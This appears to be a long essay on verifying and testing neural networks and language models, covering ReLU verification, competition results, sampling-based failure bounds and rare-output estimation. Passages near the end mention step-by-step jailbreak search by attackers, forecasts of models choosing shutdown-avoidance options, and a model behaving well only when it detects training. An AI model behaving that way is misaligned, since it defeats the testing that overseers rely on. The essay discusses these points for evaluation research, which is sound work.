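The companies had already told the government privately. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade*). Changing ciphers cannot protect data that an adversary has already copied. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

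VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration reportedly asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

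Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser argues that people gain confidence in a cipher when it withstands serious attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser thinks researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous weakness but keep looking for others. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

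The case for a pause is strongest if outsiders are unlikely to find the weaknesses on their own, because then the main danger is that someone steals the results. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, although the companies did not say in their statement whether they found the same ones. A pause would also give defenders less warning about which systems to replace first.

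## Verifying neural networks with 2^300 activation patterns

A small neural network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions has up to 2^300 (about 2 x 10^90) internal on-off patterns, far more than the 2^128 possible keys of a 128-bit cipher. But unlike ciphers, networks like this one aren't designed to resist analysis, and researchers have proved that they behave correctly on whole ranges of inputs.

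A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights learned in training, then sums the results and adds a constant. In many networks the unit then applies a rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A ReLU unit is therefore either on, passing its sum along, or off.

If we know which units are on, we can reduce the whole network to one linear formula, because the units that are off contribute nothing and the rest only add and multiply by fixed weights. That formula holds for every input that produces the same on-off pattern, called an activation pattern. Linear programming, a standard method, can quickly check whether the formula ever breaks a simple rule, such as that one output must stay below another. But n units have up to 2^n patterns. For 300 units, checking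 all 2^300 patterns at a million a second would take more than 10^76 years.

### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used an advice table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and fit in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five options: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

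Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still go wrong on inputs between the tested ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) sought to rule out such errors by proof. They first showed that it is NP-complete, in general, to decide whether any input in a given range makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output.

The proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a network. Each clause has three terms, which are 1 if true and 0 if false. One ReLU unit is enough to compute 1 − max(0, 1 − the sum of the terms), which is 0 if all three terms are false and 1 otherwise. The network then adds these results across clauses, so the total reaches the number of clauses only if the formula is satisfied. Some extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT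 quickly.

Katz and colleagues then verified the aircraft networks anyway. Their program, also called Reluplex, adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It starts with trial values for all the units, some of which may be temporarily inconsistent, such as an output that doesn't match the unit's input. It repairs these violations one by one. If it has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. After it had split about 10% of the units, the remaining ones often had only one possible state.

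One property required that a network never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested in about three and a half hours, with an average of 570 splits per network. A harder property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four others. It also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table.

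These results were a large advance in 2017, because earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single layer. They were not strictly proofs, because Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers monitored the rounding errors but could not guarantee they were harmless.

### Bounding, splitting and bounding again

Many current verifiers first search for a counterexample by adjusting the input in whichever direction brings the output closest to breaking the rule. If they find none, they try to prove that none exists.

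Suppose a network has one input, x, from 0 to 1, and three ReLU units. The first unit receives 2x − 1, the second receives x + 1 and the third receives x − 2. The output is the first unit minus the second plus the third, and we want to prove that the output is always below −0.5. Three units have eight possible activation patterns.

The verifier first computes the range of values each unit can receive, a step called bound propagation. The second unit receives between 1 and 2, so it is always on. The third receives between −2 and −1, so it is always off. The first receives between −1 and 1, so it could be on or off, which leaves two possible patterns.

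The verifier then uses the ranges to bound the output. The first unit passes on at most 1, the second at least 1 and the third nothing, so the output is at most 0. This doesn't prove the property, so the verifier considers the cases where the first unit is on and off separately. If it is on, x is at least 0.5 and the output is (2x − 1) − (x + 1) = x − 2, which is at most −1. If it is off, the output is −(x + 1), which is also at most −1. The output is below −0.5 in both cases, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs.

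A better bound would have made the split unnecessary. The first attempt failed because it allowed the first unit to be at its maximum while the second was at its minimum, even though both increase with x. The first unit's output never exceeds x on this range, so the network's output never exceeds x − (x + 1) = −1. The best verifiers bound each undecided unit with straight lines like this one and adjust the lines to make the final bound as tight as possible.

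In a larger network, the verifier repeats this process, which is called branch and bound. After each split it recalculates the ranges, which often settles more units. It drops any case in which the new bounds prove the property, and splits the others again.

Suppose the first round of bounds settles 280 of the 300 units. The other 20 have at most 2^20 patterns, about a million, and a computer checking a thousand a second would finish in under 18 minutes. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that relies on this saving. It first sets aside every unit that cannot switch within the chosen range of inputs, then moves from each linear piece of the network to its neighbours. Branch and bound usually does better still, because one bound can eliminate thousands of patterns at once.

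The saving is largest when the range of inputs is small. Katz and colleagues tested how far they could vary the inputs around a given point without changing a network's advice. For one such point, the proof took 6 seconds when the inputs varied by up to 0.01 and about four hours when they varied by up to 0.1. The network and its 2^300 patterns were the same in both cases, but a wider range generally leaves more units undecided.

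How a network is built also affects how hard it is to verify. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units, which makes verification harder. Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify, but this usually reduces accuracy. Researchers recently trained networks this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The networks trained to withstand the larger of two sizes of disturbance classified only about 57% of ordinary test images correctly.

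### Most patterns never occur

A layer of three ReLU units with two inputs cannot produce all eight on-off patterns. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces. With more units, the patterns we can write down vastly outnumber those that occur.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, in networks with random weights and under reasonable conditions, the average number of patterns grows no faster than the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. Adding layers can increase the maximum exponentially, but the bound on the average depends only on the total number of units. For 300 units and five inputs, the paper's rule of thumb gives 300^5/5!, or about 20 billion patterns, which is about 1/10^80 of the theoretical maximum.

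Training could in principle produce many more patterns than random weights do. Hanin and Rolnick tested this by training networks with 96 units to memorise random labels for points on a plane, a task where having many patterns helps. The networks started with about 4,600 patterns each, out of a theoretical maximum of 2^96 (about 8 x 10^28), and training never increased the number by more than a small factor.

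This bound doesn't help much with images. When a network has at least as many inputs as units, the bound goes back to 2^n, and even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs. The bound also only partly explains how Reluplex could verify the aircraft networks, since 20 billion is still far more than the number of splits it needed. Reluplex also searched only part of the input space and ruled out many patterns at once.

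### The 2026 competition

Developers of neural network verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 sets of problems, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances, each pairing a network with a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

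| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
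| Image classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Three tools solved all 186 aircraft instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. In the original work, some of these had taken days or never finished. PyRAT, which came third overall, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Some of this improvement comes from running on graphics processors, but much comes from better bounds.

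The logic puzzles use essentially the same construction as the NP-completeness proof. They encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and so up to 2^100 possible solutions, and four tools solved every one. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst case, because random formulas of this size are apparently easier.

A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for a network with 138 million parameters, but failed on 77 of the 200 instances for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The comparison is a little unfair, because the organisers of the transformer set had removed the easy instances, and some of the properties for the large network let only a few pixels vary. Transformers are harder partly because they multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, and these operations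 are harder to bound than a ReLU unit. Language models are also transformers, and the leading ones are much larger.

Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 190 came from five sets of image classifiers. More time helps with some of these but not all. When researchers gave the same tool up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 instances on networks trained to be verifiable, it still ran out of time on about 5%.

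Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, and the winner gave one. Most of the errors came from one tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but that set has few or no known counterexamples, so it would not expose a tool that wrongly declared properties true. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants do for software.

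The field has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, one withdrew, and the main track had 16 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN won that year too. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It solved 3,108 instances and gave no wrong answers. The organisers also adopted a more expressive language for properties, which can describe relations between several networks, and became stricter about what counts as a counterexample.

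### What the proofs cover

Most of the image properties are claims that a classifier's answer will not change if every pixel changes slightly. In the transformer set, each colour value can move by one step on a scale of 255. This range contains as many as 10^1465 different images, and a successful proof covers them all, but they all look like the same picture to a person. The proof does not cover a photograph of the same object from another angle, or show whether the classifier labels other pictures correctly.

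Some of the competition's instances involve broader properties of control systems, covering every state that a simple controller could encounter within set limits. But these controllers have only two to six state variables.

The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to people who work on language models. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another to recognise medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting lists. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, finding counterexamples in 662 of them. A proof covers infinitely many lists of numbers, but a new rewording could easily fall outside the box. The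 proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

People worried about advanced AI want assurance about much larger matters, such as whether a system will deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon, and no instance in the competition covers anything similar.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a way to get guarantees of this broader kind. Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex, is a co-author, as are Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper argues that testing is not enough for AI systems that could do great harm, and that developers should aim for quantitative guarantees.

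The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm will never happen.

The aircraft networks show why the first two components matter. Reluplex checked individual pieces of advice, but preventing collisions, the system's purpose, depends on how two aircraft move as the advice changes. Bak and Tran added this motion to the analysis in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They rounded the measurements that the network receives, so that it had fewer distinct inputs to handle, and worked backwards from collisions to see whether the aircraft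 could have started out safely. When this failed to prove the system safe, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also happened without any rounding. The networks could therefore still steer an aircraft into a collision, despite years of successful proofs about them.

Critics think this approach cannot be extended to the most worrying risks. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns a set of symbols and cannot guarantee that the world matches them. For example, proving that an AI system will not help create a dangerous virus would require a model of what viruses do in the human body. Nobody has a model that is accurate enough, and nobody could collect all the measurements it would need.

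Defenders reply that a world model can use ranges instead of exact values for uncertain quantities, and that a proof can cover everything in those ranges, much as bound propagation does. This works well for a bridge, where engineers can allow for more wind and traffic than they expect. But if the ranges are too wide, the verifier can't prove anything useful, and it is hard to see how to put narrow ranges on what a person will do after talking to a chatbot.

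Another reply is that nobody needs to verify a huge network directly. For example, a powerful AI system could propose a plan for balancing an electricity grid, with a proof that the plan keeps the grid within safe limits. A simple program could then check the proof, however many activation patterns the network that wrote it has. Dalrymple has pursued this idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. I think it is the best answer to the problem of scale, but it mainly suits tasks with well-understood mathematics. A company that wants a general-purpose assistant would still have to accept a much narrower guarantee or none.

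Defenders also expect AI to help write the world models and specifications. But so far AI has been much better at proving things about software than at deciding what to prove. A specification of harm to people would also be far harder to write and audit than one for an ordinary program.

### If verification were free

A verifier that could instantly answer any precise question about any network would remove the problem of large state counts. It would solve the remaining image instances, and developers could build much larger controllers for aircraft and cars with confidence that they met their specifications.

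A chatbot's developer could usefully check that no input of a given length makes the chatbot reveal a particular password, or that a hidden phrase never makes it produce a particular command. But the developer could not simply check whether it will ever help someone make a weapon. The same paragraph of chemistry might help one reader and be useless to another, so the answer depends on facts about people and laboratories that are not in the network.

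State counts therefore explain much of the difficulty of verifying image classifiers, but little of the difficulty that remains for the aircraft networks. For large language models, the number of states and the difficulty of specifying what to verify are both serious problems. Nobody can currently verify even the password property for a leading model. A faster verifier would help with that, but researchers would still need to define harm before they could verify that a model avoids it.

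Developers can sometimes avoid both problems by restricting what a model can do. If an AI agent can delete files only through a program that first asks for a person's approval, engineers can verify that program without analysing the network. The proof would hold whatever the model wrote, but the model could still persuade the person to approve.

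## Testing a system whose inputs can never all be tried

When developers cannot prove that a system is safe, they test it. One state-counting argument holds that such testing is nearly worthless. A prompt of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms, and a computer trying a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. Tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they seem to provide no evidence about the rest. The philosopher Marcus Arvan has argued this about language models.

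A small sample of inputs can be informative if it resembles the untested inputs, and drawing it at random makes this very likely. If testing had to cover everything to be informative, that requirement would also rule out blood tests, which use only a few millilitres of blood.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same pool. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p is 3/n, this is about e^(−3), or just under 5%, and it is lower still if p is larger. So when all n tests pass, statisticians say they are 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

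This calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, whether it has a million possible inputs or 10^470. One failure in n tests only raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The tester does need to sample inputs in a way that matches how people will use the system. Exam questions that researchers wrote by hand are not a random sample of what users will ask. The rule also puts an upper bound only on how often the system fails, so the faulty sorting network that failed on a single string of 0s and 1s would almost certainly pass.

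Testing is difficult mainly because some failures have to be kept extremely rare. The table shows what a test run with no failures can establish, and how many failures a day could still occur in a service used a billion times a day.

| Clean tests | Failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures still possible per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | below 1 in a million | 1,000 |
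| 3 billion | below 1 in a billion | 1 |

After n clean tests, the next n uses could easily include a failure or two. If people use the system a thousand times as much as the developers tested it, a clean record is compatible with up to about 3,000 failures. That many failures would be tolerable if they were spelling mistakes, but not if they were instructions that help someone build a weapon.

### 275 million miles

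In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

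Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and safer cars would take even longer. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by themselves at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

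Injuries are much more common, at about 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same rule requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. The roads, the cars and the number of situations a car might meet are the same in both calculations.

Google's project became the company Waymo, whose cars had driven about 270 million miles without a human driver when Waymo (2026) published new safety data in September. Waymo said in March that the fleet was covering more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but their 8.8 billion would still take about 42 years. Waymo's total is close to the smaller figure, but that figure applies only to miles without a death, and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo also gathered much of this evidence while carrying passengers, so that evidence could not have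 informed the decision to start carrying them.

Waymo's results are strong for crashes that are common enough to count. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's latest figure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an overall crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers and an injury crash rate 81% lower. The advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but Waymo's rate was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

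Waymo's data from Atlanta provide much less evidence about rare crashes than about common ones. Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles there (Waymo 2026), enough to compare its rates of common kinds of crash with those of human drivers. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have had none about 30% of the time.

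To conclude that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people, we have to assume that whatever prevents injuries prevents deaths too. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the causes of crashes that the miles alone do not establish. The evidence is also limited because the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In January, Zipper (2026) still considered the question open in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

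### Thirteen tests for 1,024 combinations

A tester who knows something about how faults arise can do better than choosing tests at random. Suppose a product has ten on-off settings, and so 1,024 combinations. If every fault depends on at most three settings, the tester doesn't need to try all 1,024. There are 120 ways to choose three settings and eight ways to set each trio, which makes 960 cases. Each test gives a value to all ten settings, so it covers one case for each trio, or 120 of the 960.

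The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduces covering arrays with the example of a system that has ten on/off settings. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any small group of settings. For groups of three, 13 tests cover all 960 combinations. A tester who picked tests at random would need about 74 to be 95% sure of covering them all.

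The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of settings. A system with 34 on-off switches has about 17 billion possible combinations, but 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 tests do the same for any four.

This works only if faults depend on a few settings. NIST researchers checked this against fault reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Between 89% and 99% of the faults in each depended on three factors or fewer, and none depended on more than six. These figures may somewhat understate the share of faults that depend on many factors, since people are least likely to find and report a fault that occurs only when ten factors combine. If a fault appears in only one of the 1,024 combinations, the 13 tests have about a 1.3% chance of catching it.

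Researchers have tried to apply covering arrays to neural networks. Some treat image changes, such as rain, blur or rotation, as the settings and test driving networks on combinations of them. Others treat the activity of individual units inside the network as the settings and look for tests that produce every combination within small groups of units.

The method is harder to apply to chatbots. A tester could list factors such as the language, the topic and whether the user claims to be a doctor, and cover every three-way combination. But a chatbot also responds to the exact wording, which can't be reduced to a short list of settings. There is little evidence on how many features of a prompt must combine to make a chatbot fail, so a tester has no good reason to stop at three-way combinations.

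### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

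Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's rate of harmful answers is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually include no harmful answers. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

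In one experiment, Microsoft's model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Another model then reworded the question 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, and the worst version raised the chance to 19%. Even a very precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to slightly different prompts.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

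Developers also want to know about prompts they have not tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to use a small set of test prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a particular harmful output, then looked at how quickly the highest probabilities rose as the number of prompts increased.

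Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 10^-8 chance of producing a harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^-4 chance. Testing ten times as many prompts halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a 10^-2 chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 10^-1 chance. A developer could predict this from 1,000 prompts, even if none of them had produced the harmful output.

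The researchers give a prompt with probability p a score of −log(−log p), and the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as floods, predicts this pattern for many distributions, though not all. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test set and extended it.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-case probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted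 a bell curve to all the scores.

In another test, Jones and colleagues varied the background instructions given to Claude and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability that Claude would choose the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do when acting freely.

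These results are encouraging for developers who want a warning before release. But the larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, and a popular chatbot receives billions of prompts a day. The straight-line trend might not continue to that scale, and nobody can check without running the tests that the forecast was meant to replace.

### Estimating a failure that nobody can find

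Importance sampling searches for failures and then corrects for how much the search favored them. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an example where this fails. A model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that serves as the input's fingerprint. Finding an input that produces one chosen string is infeasible. Yet we can easily estimate the probability that a random input will produce it as about one in 2^256, because the function behaves as if it picked its output at random.

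Wu and Hilton, working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, compared ways to estimate such probabilities. They tested small language models with one, two or four layers on eight kinds of random text. They used each method to estimate how often a model would predict a particular next word or word fragment when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

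One method can estimate the probability of a rare output even when none of the sampled inputs produces it. It records the model's internal state on each input and splits the state into two parts. If the parts are independent, the tester can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so 65,536 real states yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. This method performed better than ordinary sampling but worse than two versions of importance sampling.

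In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu reexamined this ranking in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, partly because their scoring rule could not handle an estimate of zero. A real tester wouldn't know the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu devised a score that allows zeros and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest outputs.

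They also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. It starts with a population of internal states, discards those furthest from producing the rare output, copies and slightly alters the rest, and repeats. If half the states survive each of 30 stages, the estimated probability is 1/2^30, or about one in a billion.

The better method depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the method that recombines states did better because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it for that reason, but would have to accept more false alarms.

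Both studies test much simpler cases than the failures people worry about. The models are tiny, the inputs are strings of unrelated words, and each "failure" is a single word. Even the true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest cases, because an event with a one-in-a-billion chance happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

### Three conditions, each one in a million

ARC now hopes to outperform sampling by understanding how a network works. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each condition has a one-in-a-million chance and the network's structure shows that they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Ordinary sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about 3 million.

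The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A tester cannot learn whether they are independent by watching each one separately, so the evidence has to come from the network's structure.

ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling. The explanation can be about as long as the network, and people need not be able to understand it. When a tester averages a network's output over n random inputs, the expected squared error is the output's variance divided by n. ARC wants a procedure that uses the explanation to match that accuracy in roughly the time it takes to run the network n times. The procedure must deduce its estimate from the network's structure,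 without assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical. To keep the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the procedure to do well on average over many questions about the network.

ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, which has about 10^30 possible inputs. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, the procedure can find the exact average output by checking 1,024 cases. If it has time to check only 512, it does only slightly better than sampling. This is why ARC aims to match sampling in every case and hopes the same procedure will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

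The principle is unproved, and ARC has no formal definition of deducing an estimate from structure. Even if suitable explanations exist, developers would have to find them, which ARC conjectures would take about as much computation as training the network. In 2026 work described by Parulekar and Liu, ARC researchers beat sampling on wide networks with random weights, including for some rare events, but nobody has done the same for a large trained language model. Such an estimate would also be weaker than a compact proof, which uses a network's structure to guarantee a limit on its errors.

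### When the inputs change

A sample drawn before release is a reliable guide only if the system and its inputs stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, makes this point about the mileage calculation in a message quoted by Derek Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strigini agrees with Kalra and Paddock that establishing safety from accident-free driving alone takes a very long time, and notes that the calculation assumes neither the car nor its use changes. Strictly speaking, the mileage count has to start again after a software update or a move to a snowy city.

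A change in how people use a system can matter far more than the number of tests. Suppose a chatbot fails half the time on a kind of request that makes up one in 10 million of the test prompts. It has about an 86% chance of passing all of 3 million tests. If a news story then makes that request 10,000 times more common, the chatbot will fail once in every 2,000 uses, or 500,000 times a day if it is used a billion times a day. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such changes, though they suggest that developers could keep updating the forecasts as new prompts come in.

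Attackers make the same problem more extreme because they look for inputs that fail. If a question has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who asks it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. Other attackers adjust a prompt step by step, keeping the changes that bring the model closer to complying. They might find a prompt that random testing would not find in a trillion attempts, then publish it for anyone to use.

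The size of the input space matters when someone is attacking the system, because the attacker has more inputs to try and the developer has more to defend against. A developer can hire people to attack the system before release, but if they find nothing, the developer can't use a formula like 3/n to estimate how likely a better attacker is to succeed. The pessimists are right that tests cannot rule out an input that makes the system fail, but tests can show that ordinary users will rarely come across one.

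Wu and Hilton also point out that a model might look for clues about whether it is in training or in real use, and behave well only in training. A clean test record would then be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

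## The prediction that large neural networks could not generalise

A neural network trains on a tiny sample of the inputs it will later receive, and it generalises if it also gives the right answers on inputs outside that sample. Before deep learning succeeded, researchers commonly assumed that a network with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than training examples would overfit, memorising the examples without learning the pattern behind them. They expected this because such a network can fit its examples in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of which give wrong answers on other inputs.

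This is probably the clearest test of a state-counting argument in machine learning, because the count is correct and the prediction is easy to check.

### Four-digit addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope use the failure of this prediction to argue against fears of scheming. Their example comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), for which Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers (10,000 x 10,000) and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The number of possible functions from pairs to sums is therefore 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828.

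One training set had 992 problems. Fixing the right answers to those leaves the answers to the other 99,999,008 pairs free, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is addition. A function picked uniformly at random from these would get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million sums right. Fewer than one in 10^184,000,000 of the functions would get even half of those sums right.

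Belrose and Pope point out that the trained networks do generalise to new sums. Wider networks also usually generalise better, although the count would lead one to expect larger networks to do worse, since they can compute more of the bad functions. The expectation that larger models do worse does hold over a limited range of sizes. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe experiments from 2019 in which Belkin and colleagues gradually enlarged several kinds of model. Errors on new data fell at first, rose as the models became just large enough to fit every training example, then fell again as they grew further.

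The unstated premise is that training picks evenly from all the functions that fit, which is the principle of indifference applied to functions.

### The classical bound

The number of functions also appears in a sound theorem. Suppose a network can compute any of N functions (its hypothesis class), and training finds one that is correct on all m randomly drawn examples. We want to know how large m must be before we can trust that function on new inputs.

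By the calculation behind the 3/n rule for testers, a function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs gets m random examples all right with probability below e^(−εm). But a tester checks one fixed system, whereas training searches through N functions for one that passes. The chance that any bad function passes is at most N times as large, or N x e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, we need

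m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

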